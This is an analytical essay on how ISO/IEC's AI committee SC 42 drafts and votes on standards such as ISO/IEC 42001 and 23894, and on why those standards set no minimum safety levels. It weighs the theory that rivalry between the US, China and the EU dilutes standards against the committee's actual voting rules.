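# Consensus voting and the safety content of ISO/IEC AI standards

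## How ISO and IEC write and approve an AI standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental bodies in Geneva that publish voluntary technical standards on everything from paper sizes to electrical safety. Their members are national standards organisations, one per country. Since 2017 they have had a joint committee for artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out what an organisation must do to manage the AI it develops or uses. Another, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing AI risk. Neither standard sets a minimum level of safety for AI systems.

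The United States, China and several EU countries all work in this committee, and its texts are meant to pass by consensus. One explanation for the missing safety levels is that rival countries can agree only on a text that requires little of anyone. Testing that explanation requires knowing who votes on a draft, when they vote, and with how much disagreement a draft can still pass.

The wording of a standard matters to governments whether or not the standard is voluntary. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives International Standards a special status, as ISO/IEC (2026) note at the start of the Directives, Part 1, the rulebook for all the work described here. National regulations can also incorporate a standard by reference, and the cover of every final draft includes a reminder of this.

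### The committee and its voters

JTC 1, the joint technical committee for information technology, has 22 subcommittees and more than 3,200 published standards, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology*. It voted to create SC 42, its subcommittee for AI, at a plenary in Vladivostok, and SC 42 first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018. According to the *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025), the ISO board that oversees technical work had comments on the plan to create SC 42, and SC 42 responded at the Beijing meeting partly by adding societal concerns to its programme. SC 42 was formally established in May 2018.

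The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat. The chair is Wael Diab, an American whose term can run until the end of 2027, according to ISO's committee page. People from other countries hold many of the lower posts. The heads of the five main working groups come from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). All these officers must set aside any national position while acting in their roles, and the chair has no vote.

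Each country has one vote, cast by its national body. If a country has separate members in ISO and IEC, the two must share a single delegation. A national body can join SC 42 as a participating member (P-member), which must vote, or as an observing member (O-member), which can comment and attend meetings. In September 2025 the committee had 49 P-members and 26 O-members. It was much smaller when work on ISO/IEC 42001 began, with 31 P-members and 16 O-members in December 2020, according to ISO. The EU has no vote, but each member state that joins has one. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists ten EU countries among the P-members for JTC 1's May 2026 plenary, along with the United States, China and Russia.

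A national body is usually not a government ministry, though it can be close to one. ANSI is a private non-profit organisation, while China's member, the Standardization Administration, is a state agency. Under the Directives, each body must take account of all the interests concerned in its country before it votes, and should abstain if the country has no agreed view. In practice, a national committee of specialists works out the position. For the United States, ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) names the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a forum made up mostly of technology companies, as administrator of the advisory group for JTC 1. The American vote on an AI standard therefore starts as the position of whoever takes part in that group.

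P-members appoint the experts who draft the text in working groups, but those experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent their country. ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (2026) accepts that experts have interests to protect and will bring them to the group, and does not count this as a conflict of interest so long as they work towards consensus. Outside organisations, including the European Commission, Consumers International and the OECD, also take part as liaison members of SC 42. They have no vote, but the committee must treat their comments as it treats those of national bodies.

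### From proposal to publication

A text passes through a fixed series of drafts. The table lists the main steps and the test at each under the current rules.

| Stage | Draft | Time allowed | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks, or 8 | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and at least five P-members that approve and name experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the working group |
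| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks for comments | Consensus of P-members, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft (DIS) | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative |
| Approval | Final draft (FDIS) | 6 weeks | Same as for the enquiry draft |

ISO/IEC 42001 took a little over four years to go from idea to publication. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the subject in Tokyo in October 2019. Management system standards like this one need a justification study before work can start, and the committee approved the study in April 2020. In October 2020 it approved the project plan and gave the work to Working Group 1, which deals with foundational standards.

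Most of the negotiation takes place in the next two stages. The working group revises its draft until the experts agree on it. The committee draft then goes to the national bodies, and the Directives describe this as the principal stage for taking their comments into account. The committee has to respond to every comment, and it can circulate revised drafts until the chair finds consensus or the committee gives up. The resulting table of comments and decisions, called the disposition of comments, would be the natural place to look for weakened provisions, but outsiders can't readily see it.

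The enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 42001 became public in late 2022. At the enquiry stage, every national body in ISO and IEC may vote, whether or not it belongs to the committee. If the draft passes and needs no technical change, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and normally puts a final draft to a second vote. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), was open for this second vote from 6 October to 1 December 2023. The rules at the time required JTC 1 committees to skip the second vote when no technical changes were due. The committee must therefore have made technical changes after the enquiry vote, though the dates don't show whether those changes improved the standard.

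Nobody can change the substance of the standard at the final ballot. National bodies vote yes, vote no or abstain, and the committee keeps any comments for the next review. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023, seventeen days after voting closed.

### What counts as consensus

ISO and IEC use "consensus" in a technical sense that is weaker than the everyday one. Their definition, taken from an older guide to standards terms, is "general agreement" marked by the absence of "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also seek to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note, consensus "need not imply unanimity".

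The outcome then depends almost entirely on whether opposition counts as "sustained". A party must have expressed the objection at a minuted meeting and must maintain it. The objection must be incompatible with what the rest of the committee agrees on, and an important part of the concerned interests must support it. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, who those concerned interests are. If it finds that the opposition is not sustained, it records the objection and carries on. If it finds that the opposition is sustained, it must try in good faith to resolve it, but it does not have to succeed. Under the Directives, a sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The losing side can appeal.

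A single country, even a large one, has no formal power to hold up a committee draft by refusing to agree. It has to persuade the leadership that its objection represents something important. If the leadership is in doubt about a revised committee draft, approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting may be enough to send it on to enquiry. This leaves the chair a lot of discretion, and chairs probably give more weight to an objection from the United States or China than to one from Luxembourg, although the rules do not require them to.

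SC 42 seems to prefer consensus to majority voting. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) begins with a notice that resolutions passed unanimously unless marked otherwise. This is weak evidence about the standards themselves, because plenary resolutions mostly launch ballots, set up groups and appoint people, while disputes over wording come up in the working groups.

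### How the votes are counted

Once a draft reaches the enquiry stage, consensus in this sense drops out and arithmetic takes over. The notion of sustained opposition does not apply to ballots on the enquiry draft or the final draft. Two conditions must both hold:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and everyone else, are negative.

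Abstentions do not count in either calculation. If 49 P-members respond, nine of them abstain, and no other country votes, 40 votes count. The first condition would allow 13 negative votes but the second only 10, so the second determines how many countries are needed to stop the draft. The first condition is stricter only when many countries from outside the P-membership vote, more than one for every three P-members.

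A national body that finds a draft unacceptable has to vote no; it cannot vote yes on condition that the committee changes the text. A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments. If the comments are not clearly technical, the committee's manager has to contact the national body within two weeks, and an unresolved disagreement goes to the management board. A national body can still object for political or commercial reasons, but it has to give a technical objection as well.

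### What the 2026 Directives changed

ISO/IEC 42001 was approved under an earlier version of the Directives, which had special provisions for JTC 1. The single edition for ISO and IEC replaced that version on 5 October 2026, and ISO said the change cut the length of the rules by more than half. The rules most relevant here changed little. The JTC 1 text (ISO/IEC, 2023) has the same definition of consensus, the same statement that there is no right of veto, and the same thresholds of two-thirds and one-quarter.

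The changes mainly affect timing and the chair's powers. The final ballot in JTC 1 now lasts six weeks instead of eight. Committees used to choose a development track of 18, 24 or 36 months. Now every project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to a year for an International Standard, and a project that misses the limit lapses automatically. ISO/IEC 42001 would have met the 36-month limit with a couple of weeks to spare, counting from the approval of its project plan. According to ISO's (2026) circular on the new edition, the chair can now skip the committee draft without a committee decision, although the Directives advise against this where consensus could suffer. A chair who used that power freely would remove the stage at which national bodies have the most opportunity to argue about substance.

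Two smaller rule changes are relevant to bargaining. The 2023 rules expressly allowed a national body that voted against an enquiry draft to name the technical changes that would change its vote to yes. That sentence has been removed, but a delegation can still make the same offer in its comments. On projects that ISO committees run jointly, only the votes of the lead committee's P-members used to count towards approval. Now the votes of all the participating committees' P-members count, with one vote per country. This could matter for SC 42, which by 2025 had more joint working groups than working groups of its own.

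### Documents, verbs and requirements

Besides International Standards, SC 42 can publish a Technical Specification, which may contain binding provisions but suits a subject still under development, or a Technical Report, which may contain no requirements, recommendations or permissions. Documents with less authority are easier to approve. A Technical Specification needs the approval of two-thirds of the P-members voting, with no enquiry ballot, and a Technical Report needs a simple majority. A fourth type, the Publicly Available Specification, meets urgent market needs and also requires a simple majority. A committee whose draft standard fails its ballot can publish the text as a Technical Specification instead, so a lower grade of document sometimes means that members could not agree on a standard. It can also mean that the technology is immature. SC 42's work on functional safety, the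 branch of engineering that deals with control systems whose failure could injure someone, began with a Technical Report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It is continuing with a series of Technical Specifications that the committee may later turn into a full standard.

The force of a sentence in a document depends on its verb. Part 2 of the Directives, which governs drafting, reserves "shall" for requirements, which a user must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a user can decline and still conform, and "may" gives permission. Changing one "shall" to "should" in a late draft can therefore remove an obligation while leaving the topic, the heading and nearly all of the words unchanged. A sentence's force also depends on whether it appears in normative text, including normative annexes, which a user must follow or take into account, or in informative text, which only explains.

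Requirements worded with "shall" can differ greatly in what they oblige the user to do. A process requirement obliges the user to carry out an activity. For example, clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to define and carry out an AI risk assessment, and an auditor can check that it did. The clause sets no limit on the level of risk that the assessment may find. Its position in the document follows a common template that ISO and IEC prescribe for management system standards on any subject.

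A performance requirement requires the user of a standard to achieve a measured result. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four grades of reliability. At the third grade, a safety function that runs continuously must average fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. A manufacturer whose failure rate is higher does not meet the requirement, even if its procedures are excellent.

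## What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 require and what they leave open

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation, whatever its size, that provides or uses products or services with AI in them. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the main requirements, in the order the common template prescribes, and four annexes follow. An outside auditor can certify an organisation that meets the requirements. Since July 2025, a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out the competence these auditors need.

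An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, though people can easily mistake it for an assessment of the AI itself. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for adding technical checks to these audits, stresses that conformity does not certify a deployed system as safe or secure. The main reason is that clause 6 lets the organisation decide how much risk it will accept and what it will do about the rest.

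### Risk criteria and risk assessment

The organisation makes two important choices before it reaches clause 6. Under clause 4.3, it sets the boundaries of its management system, which may cover only part of the company. Under clause 5.2, its top management writes an AI policy. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system, but management largely decides the rest.

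Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to set criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". ISO/IEC 42001 neither states nor refers to a minimum level of safety here, where a standard that had one would do so. A note refers to two guidance documents on deciding how much risk to take on, but notes in ISO and IEC standards contain no requirements.

The meaning of "risk" is partly up to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which covers good surprises as well as bad ones. Safety engineers generally use the narrower definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A note to clause 6.1.1 lets the organisation choose the narrower definition instead. *AI Cards* (2024), which proposes a documentation format for the EU's AI Act, points out that the broad definition, as used in ISO/IEC 23894, has no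 connection to harm to individuals.

That criticism is only half right for ISO/IEC 42001, because clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to design a risk assessment that analyses the potential consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. The organisation must also assess how likely those consequences are, where applicable, and compare the results with its criteria. A company that looked only at its own legal costs would not conform. Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", so an auditor would have grounds to object if the company had guessed its system's error rate.

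The clause does not prescribe a method of assessment. According to the introduction, the document avoids specific guidance on management processes and lets the organisation combine existing frameworks, other standards and its own experience. Clause 6.1.4 adds an assessment of an AI system's impact on people and society, defined as a documented process in which the organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses the impacts. The definition sets no limit on the impact that may remain afterwards.

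*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) concludes that the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from context, contracts or law. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation's policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and a note to clause 4.1 mentions prohibited uses of AI, so the management system should include any limit set by law. If no law sets a limit, the only limit is the one the organisation sets for itself.

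### Controls and who approves the remaining risk

Once the organisation has assessed its risks, clause 6.1.3 requires it to treat them. It chooses treatment options and determines which controls (measures that maintain or modify a risk) it needs. It then compares those controls with the list in Annex A to check that it has left out nothing necessary. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which matches the list to a Singaporean framework for testing AI, gives the titles of all 38 controls.

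| Group in Annex A | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | AI policy, review of the policy |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, reporting of concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Data, tooling, computing, human resources |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Process, effects on individuals, effects on society |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Design process, verification and validation, monitoring, event logs |
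| A.7 Data | 5 | Acquisition, quality, provenance |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | User documentation, communication of incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Processes for responsible use, intended use |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Suppliers, customers |

None of the 38 control titles names a result that an AI system must reach, and six are about documentation or record-keeping. AI Verify Foundation links the safety part of its own framework only to groups A.5 and A.6, which have 13 controls between them. The control on verification and validation comes closest to a test of the system. The organisation also sets any threshold for data quality, because the standard defines data quality as data meeting "the organization's data requirements for a specific context".

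Annex A is normative, but an organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 of its controls. Clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to compare its controls with those in the annex and to produce a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies including or excluding each one. One acceptable reason for excluding a control is that the organisation's own risk assessment found it unnecessary. A note also allows the organisation to exclude whole control objectives, either in general or for particular systems. Annex B, about 25 pages of advice on implementing the controls, is also normative, but the organisation only has to "consider" the advice.

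These choices depend on one another. If an organisation sets a high limit for tolerable risk under clause 6.1.1, fewer of its risks exceed that limit, so it needs fewer controls and can justify more exclusions. The statement of applicability provides some protection against carelessness, because it must reflect all identified risks and the measures taken against them. An auditor can object if a serious risk appears in the assessment but has no corresponding entry in the statement. The auditor has much weaker grounds to object if the organisation has documented the risk and judged it tolerable.

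Finally, "designated management" must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment. Clause 6.1.3 does not require agreement from a regulator, an outside expert or the people who would bear the risk. It does require the organisation to make information about the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which is a weak duty of disclosure.

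### Two employers and one screening model

Suppose two employers buy the same model for screening CVs. In testing, the model rejects 12% of qualified applicants. Each employer receives 1,000 applications a year from qualified people, so the model on its own would reject 120 of them.

The first employer has set its limit at 2%. The measured rate is well above that, so the employer has to treat the risk. It tells its recruiters to read every CV the model rejects, and they catch nine out of ten mistakes. That leaves 12 wrongful rejections a year, or 1.2%, which management accepts.

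The second employer has set its limit at 20%, runs the same test and gets the same 12%. It records how a wrongful rejection affects the applicant, compares the rate with its limit, finds the risk acceptable and explains in its statement of applicability why it needs no further controls. Management signs off, and 120 qualified people a year are wrongly rejected, ten times as many as at the first employer.

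Both employers can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, because each has set criteria, carried out an assessment, compared the results with the criteria, considered Annex A and obtained approval. The second employer's auditor could ask whether a limit of 20% fits the company's AI policy, but the company wrote that policy. The auditor could also ask about discrimination law if the rejections fell mainly on one ethnic group, but that constraint would come from the law rather than the standard.

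The stricter employer is in fact more likely than the second to fail an audit. If its recruiters grow careless, the rate could rise to 3% without anyone reacting. The employer would then be ignoring its own criteria, and the auditor should record a nonconformity (a failure to fulfil a requirement). The second employer would still pass with a rate four times as high.

A performance requirement would treat the two differently. It might read:

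> The screening system, including any human review, shall wrongly reject no more than 5% of at least 2,000 randomly chosen qualified applicants when tested using the method in Annex X.

The first employer passes with 1.2% and the second fails with 12%, even if its management is willing to accept that rate. The 5% limit in this example is arbitrary, and a committee would have to debate it. The committee would also have to define a qualified applicant and specify how to identify one, which is hard when an employer never interviews the people it rejects. The formula is simply the number of qualified applicants rejected divided by the number of qualified applicants tested. The committee would also need a rule for sampling error, because with 2,000 applicants and a true rate of 5%, the measured rate will usually be between about 4% and 6%.

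Such a sentence therefore combines a measurement method with a limit. A committee can agree on the method and leave the limit to the user.

### ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance

Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 (published in 2023) is an International Standard, but it contains only guidance. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that organisations can't be certified against it. They may adapt the guidance to their circumstances.

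ISO/IEC 23894 takes its structure from ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on managing risk of any kind. A comparison by NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, lists clause headings of ISO/IEC 23894, including "Leadership and commitment", "Integration" and "Design". These headings and their numbers match those in the 2018 edition of ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 23894 adds advice specific to AI, but neither standard contains requirements.

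The two AI standards are loosely connected. Notes to clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 mention ISO/IEC 23894 as a source of help with managing risk and deciding how much to accept. An employer deciding between 2% and 20% could consult ISO/IEC 23894 for factors to consider, but would not find the answer there. An auditor could not fault the employer for ignoring it.

*AI Cards* reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found both standards insufficient for the requirements of the AI Act. The European standards body CEN still adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European Standard in March 2026. That adoption does not make it a harmonised standard under the Act, which would give companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also makes this distinction.

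### SC 42's technical documents

SC 42 also writes about subjects other than management. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a reseller's list of the committee's output, counts 45 published documents, and a good number of them deal with the measurement, testing or engineering of AI systems. The table covers the main ones. Its fifth column is based on the documents' titles and scope statements. A threshold could sit in a clause that the scope doesn't mention, but that seems unlikely for something so important to users.

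| Document | Subject | Type | Defines a measure? | Pass mark in its scope? | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 4213 | Performance of classification models | Technical Specification | Yes | No | Published 2022 |
| DIS 4213 | The same, plus three other kinds of task | International Standard | Yes | No | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks, existing methods | Technical Report | Describes existing ones | No | Published 2021 |
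| 24029-2 | Robustness of neural networks, formal methods | International Standard | Methods of proof | No | Published 2023 |
| 5259-2 | Data quality | International Standard | Yes | No | Published 2024 |
| TS 42119-2 | Testing of AI systems, overview | Technical Specification | Yes, for test coverage | No | Published 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Technical Specification | Guidance on methods | No | Final draft, 2026 |
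| 42119-8 | Benchmarking and red teaming of generative AI | Standard in preparation | Methods planned | No | Before the April 2026 plenary |
| TR 42106 | Benchmarking of AI quality characteristics | Technical Report | Overview only | No | Final ballot closed February 2026 |
| TS 22440, parts 1 to 3 | Functional safety | Technical Specifications | No | No, but part 1 works with standards that have them | Part 3 a committee draft, April 2026 |
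| TS 8200 | Controllability | Technical Specification | Partly, the cost of transferring control | No | Published 2024 |
| 24970 | Event logging | International Standard | No | No | Final draft, 2026 |

The document most relevant to the two employers is ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), or TS 4213. A CV screener is a classifier, since it sorts applicants into two groups, and its wrongful rejection rate is a measure of classification performance. TS 4213 specifies how to measure such performance. It requires the person doing the measuring to use a sound method and report it properly. A test report can conform whether the model is right 60% or 99% of the time.

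SC 42 is now turning this document into a full International Standard, which will give it more authority. The replacement, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, also covers models that predict numbers, group similar items or recommend products, but its purpose is still to specify methods of measurement. It reached the enquiry stage on 29 May 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record.

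The robustness series divides responsibility in much the same way. Robustness means that a neural network's output stays stable when its input changes slightly. With formal methods, an engineer can sometimes prove this mathematically for every change below a given size, instead of testing a sample of changes. The engineer must first decide how large a change matters, and a sensible size for a medical scan may be useless for a traffic camera. ISO/IEC 24029-2 helps the engineer choose and apply a method of proof, but it leaves the user to decide how large a change the network must withstand and for what share of inputs the proof must succeed.

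ISO/IEC 5259-2 similarly defines measurable characteristics of data quality, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, for both structured data, such as databases, and unstructured data, such as text and images. A company can use these characteristics to check whether its training data meet its requirements. This would give an auditor something to verify under the data quality control in Annex A, although the company would still write the requirements.

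ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the company to use them, however. It lists only one normative reference, meaning a document whose content forms part of its own requirements, and that is ISO/IEC 22989, which covers concepts and terminology. An organisation can therefore conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without consulting TS 4213 or ISO/IEC 5259-2.

#### Testing and benchmarks

The ISO/IEC 42119 series deals with testing. Its second part, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, includes tests of data quality, model performance and robustness, along with coverage measures, which show how much of a system the tests have exercised. Full coverage means the tests were thorough, but it doesn't determine how many of them the system should pass.

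MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reports that parts 2 and 3 of ISO/IEC's Testing of AI series cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised test methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MLCommons has one for safety, AILuminate, and several for speed. A standard could require a minimum score on a benchmark, but when it only cites one as an example, a user can conform to the standard with another benchmark or none. MLCommons also described both parts as having reached the publication stage, but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026) was still a draft in 2026.

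Singapore has proposed an eighth part for generative AI, covering benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. TechNode Global, a technology news site, reported that SC 42 would discuss it at its April 2026 plenary in Singapore. The stated aim is to make test results reproducible and comparable. If the project succeeds, two laboratories that test the same chatbot should get similar results. The proposal as reported sets no limit for those results, but a regulator or customer could then set one with some confidence in what it meant.

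A separate project, ISO/IEC 23282, covers the evaluation of language systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) includes in its scope quantitative metrics and "requirements on the implementation of the described metrics". As in TS 4213, those requirements govern how the evaluator computes a score. The committee hoped to publish in October 2025, but its September 2025 plan still listed the enquiry draft among the next year's tasks.

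The committee's older survey of trustworthiness in AI, Technical Report TR 24028, discusses how to assess reliability, accuracy, safety and security, but explicitly excludes "the specification of levels of trustworthiness" from its scope. This exclusion is weaker evidence than it looks, because a Technical Report cannot contain requirements anyway. It does show that the committee had considered levels and set them aside early.

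#### Controllability, logging and functional safety

Controllability is close to what many people mean by AI safety. SC 42 has a Technical Specification on it, TS 8200, which addresses whether a person or another system can observe what an AI system is doing and take over from it. It covers the process of transferring control, the cost of the transfer, and the response to uncertainty during it. A performance requirement for a self-driving car might set the maximum number of seconds for a driver to regain control. The scope of TS 8200 describes a "basic framework" with principles, characteristics and approaches, and includes no such maximum.

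Logging standards have less need for limits. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 24970, sets requirements for recording events in AI systems and is meant for use with a risk management system. An investigator could use these records to find out why a system failed. ISO/IEC's ballot record shows that voting on the draft closed on 11 February 2026, and a later ISO/IEC 24970 listing shows it as a final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German national body, already gives it a 2026 publication number. These requirements apply to the AI system itself, so SC 42 does impose technical obligations on systems in some areas. The logging requirements only cover what a system records, however, so a dangerous system can still meet them.

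The functional safety series comes closest to setting a pass mark. SC 42 is developing it with the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, which defines four grades of reliability. Their first joint publication, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), was a Technical Report, so it could provide information but not set requirements. Part 1 of the new series, TS 22440-1, will contain requirements on processes, methods, techniques and architectures. The DIN project page *Artificial intelligence* states that users should apply it alongside existing functional safety standards.

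The link to those standards matters because they already set numerical targets. For example, a factory robot might use a neural network to detect people and stop the arm. If the risk calls for safety integrity level 3 under IEC 61508, the safety function must stay below that level's maximum failure rate, whether or not it uses AI. TS 22440-1 would govern how engineers may use the network in that function, but the failure limit would still come from IEC 61508.

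The series also covers using conventional technology to keep an AI-controlled machine safe. For example, a light curtain might cut a robot's power whenever someone steps too close. The reliability target then applies to the curtain, and the AI that steers the robot's arm can make frequent mistakes without the system missing that target. This is often the more sensible design, but it means that even a strict safety standard may require little of the AI.

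SC 42 had hoped to publish all three parts on 1 April 2026, but the comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* did not close until 11 April.

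## The argument that rivalry weakens the text, tested against the voting rules

SC 42's members have agreed on ways to measure a classifier's errors, a neural network's stability and the quality of a dataset, but have left others to decide what level of each is acceptable. Perhaps the United States, China and the EU countries can agree on a method but would never agree on a limit. If so, the committee has to drop whatever the most reluctant major member refuses, and it ends up with a text about procedure because a country can follow a procedure without changing what it tolerates.

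### The case for dilution

The argument doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. The United States, China and the EU countries all have something to gain from a common AI standard, since a company can show the same certificate to customers everywhere, but they want different content in it. *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights* (Tripathi, 2025), a master's thesis based on public documents, describes a Chinese preference for security and state control, an American preference for voluntary alignment and a European effort to get fundamental rights into standards. All of them can accept a requirement that an organisation set its own risk criteria. Replacing that requirement with a specific number would suit one country's laws or companies better than another's, and because the disadvantaged countries would see this immediately, the number is the first thing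 negotiators drop.

Governments have encouraged this reading in how they talk about standards. Barrett (2024), in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, notes that the American, European and Australian strategies all ask for standards that reflect their own values and interests. Delegates who took such instructions literally would have little room to compromise on a limit. But Barrett concludes that any capture or distortion of ISO and IEC is "yet to become apparent".

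*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) comes closest to stating the argument for AI. It recommends that different groups of countries write different types of standard. A group of mostly allied countries would set safety thresholds for frontier models (highly capable models that could be dangerous), because these thresholds should "reflect the risk appetite and values of like-minded actors". A group that includes China would write process and management standards, such as incident response plans. SC 42, whose membership is worldwide, would mainly standardize vocabulary and technical interfaces.

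This is a forecast that rests mostly on judgements about each group's speed, legitimacy and expertise. It doesn't fit SC 42's record very well, because the committee, with both the United States and China as members, has published a management system standard, which is work the paper assigns to a smaller group. The paper also recommends process standards for the allied countries, so a standard's focus on process isn't evidence that rivals wrote it.

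Better evidence comes from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), which draws on interviews with 50 experts who know AI standards work at first hand. Its case study is fairness in language models. Some interviewees doubted that an international committee could settle a question like fairness, since countries differ in their values and equality laws. One said that a standard based on the American four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK. Under this rule of thumb, a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. Another said that committees tend to concentrate on what counts as a "proper procedure" and don't resolve the ethical question.

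That is roughly the mechanism the rivalry argument needs, but the United States and the United Kingdom are allies, and their discrimination laws still differ. If a number fails because it conflicts with a country's law, it would also fail in a committee of allies.

Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), written when SC 42 was a year old, was more hopeful. It described standards bodies as organisations "where opposing perspectives can be reconciled", although the work might become more contentious over time. The effect of rivalry may vary by subject. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes technology "splintering into rival blocs that no longer share standards", but also describes the major powers as beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks. Rivalry should weaken a text only where the rivals want different things. If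 Washington and Beijing both wanted a strict limit on some catastrophic risk, their rivalry over chips would be no reason to leave the limit out.

### The theory behind it

The idea that the most reluctant party sets the level of ambition comes from research on fishing. In *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal studied how countries around the north-east Atlantic managed shared stocks. He proposed a "law of the least ambitious program", under which collective action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". The law applies when all significant parties have to agree and they judge the measure on its own merits, so that nobody can win over a reluctant party with a concession on something else.

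ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 may not meet either condition. Its rules allow a draft to pass over objections, so unanimity is at most customary. It also had 61 active projects in September 2025, and delegations that disagree about one could trade support on another. They would have to do this quietly because, under the Directives, they are expected to give technical reasons for a negative vote.

*The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), by the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, explains what happens when the parties fail to agree. It compares West German federalism with the European Community, two systems in which governments made many decisions jointly and needed unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement. If they couldn't agree on a change, the existing policy usually continued. A government that benefited from an outdated policy could therefore keep it in place by refusing every alternative, and it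 could block changes to the voting rule in the same way.

SC 42 was not in this trap when it wrote the first edition of ISO/IEC 42001, because without an agreement there would have been no international standard and each country would have remained free to write its own rules. A revision is different, because the first edition can stay in force while members argue about the second.

Scharpf later gave a reason to expect strict limits even from countries that disagree. In 1997 work on European regulation, he distinguished rules for products from rules for how factories make them. Countries with high and low standards could often agree on strict product rules, because they all wanted to sell in one market and the stricter countries could otherwise keep foreign goods out. They found it much harder to agree on production rules, such as limits on a factory's emissions, because these raised costs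 without opening any market. A limit on an AI system's error rate is a product rule in this sense. If the pattern carries over, American and Chinese exporters might prefer one demanding limit to several conflicting ones.

### Breadth and depth

A related argument is that a large membership weakens the text. In a 1996 article, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. A wider membership is more likely to include states that will accept only a shallow agreement. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they proposed that a few committed states start alone and admit others gradually, the most enthusiastic first. Their model suggests that cooperation will then be deeper than if everyone had joined at the start.

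SC 42 can't choose its members this way. The Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) let any national body join or leave a committee at any time, regardless of how enthusiastic it is about the work. Under these rules, SC 42 grew from 31 P-members to 49 in under five years. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests something closer to gradual admission. Government AI safety institutes in allied countries would write a standard together and could later submit it to SC 42 as a proposed international standard. The wider committee would then start from a text that already contained thresholds, and anyone who objected to them would have to argue for their removal.

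Michael Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) showed that the trade-off depends on assuming that all members adopt the same policy. If each state can commit to its own level, a reluctant state can promise little while the others still promise a lot. This argument can apply to an international standard even though everyone gets the same text, because one text can contain several levels. IEC 61508, for example, has four grades of reliability, and people who disagree about which grade a machine needs can still use the same definitions.

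### How many countries it takes to defeat a draft

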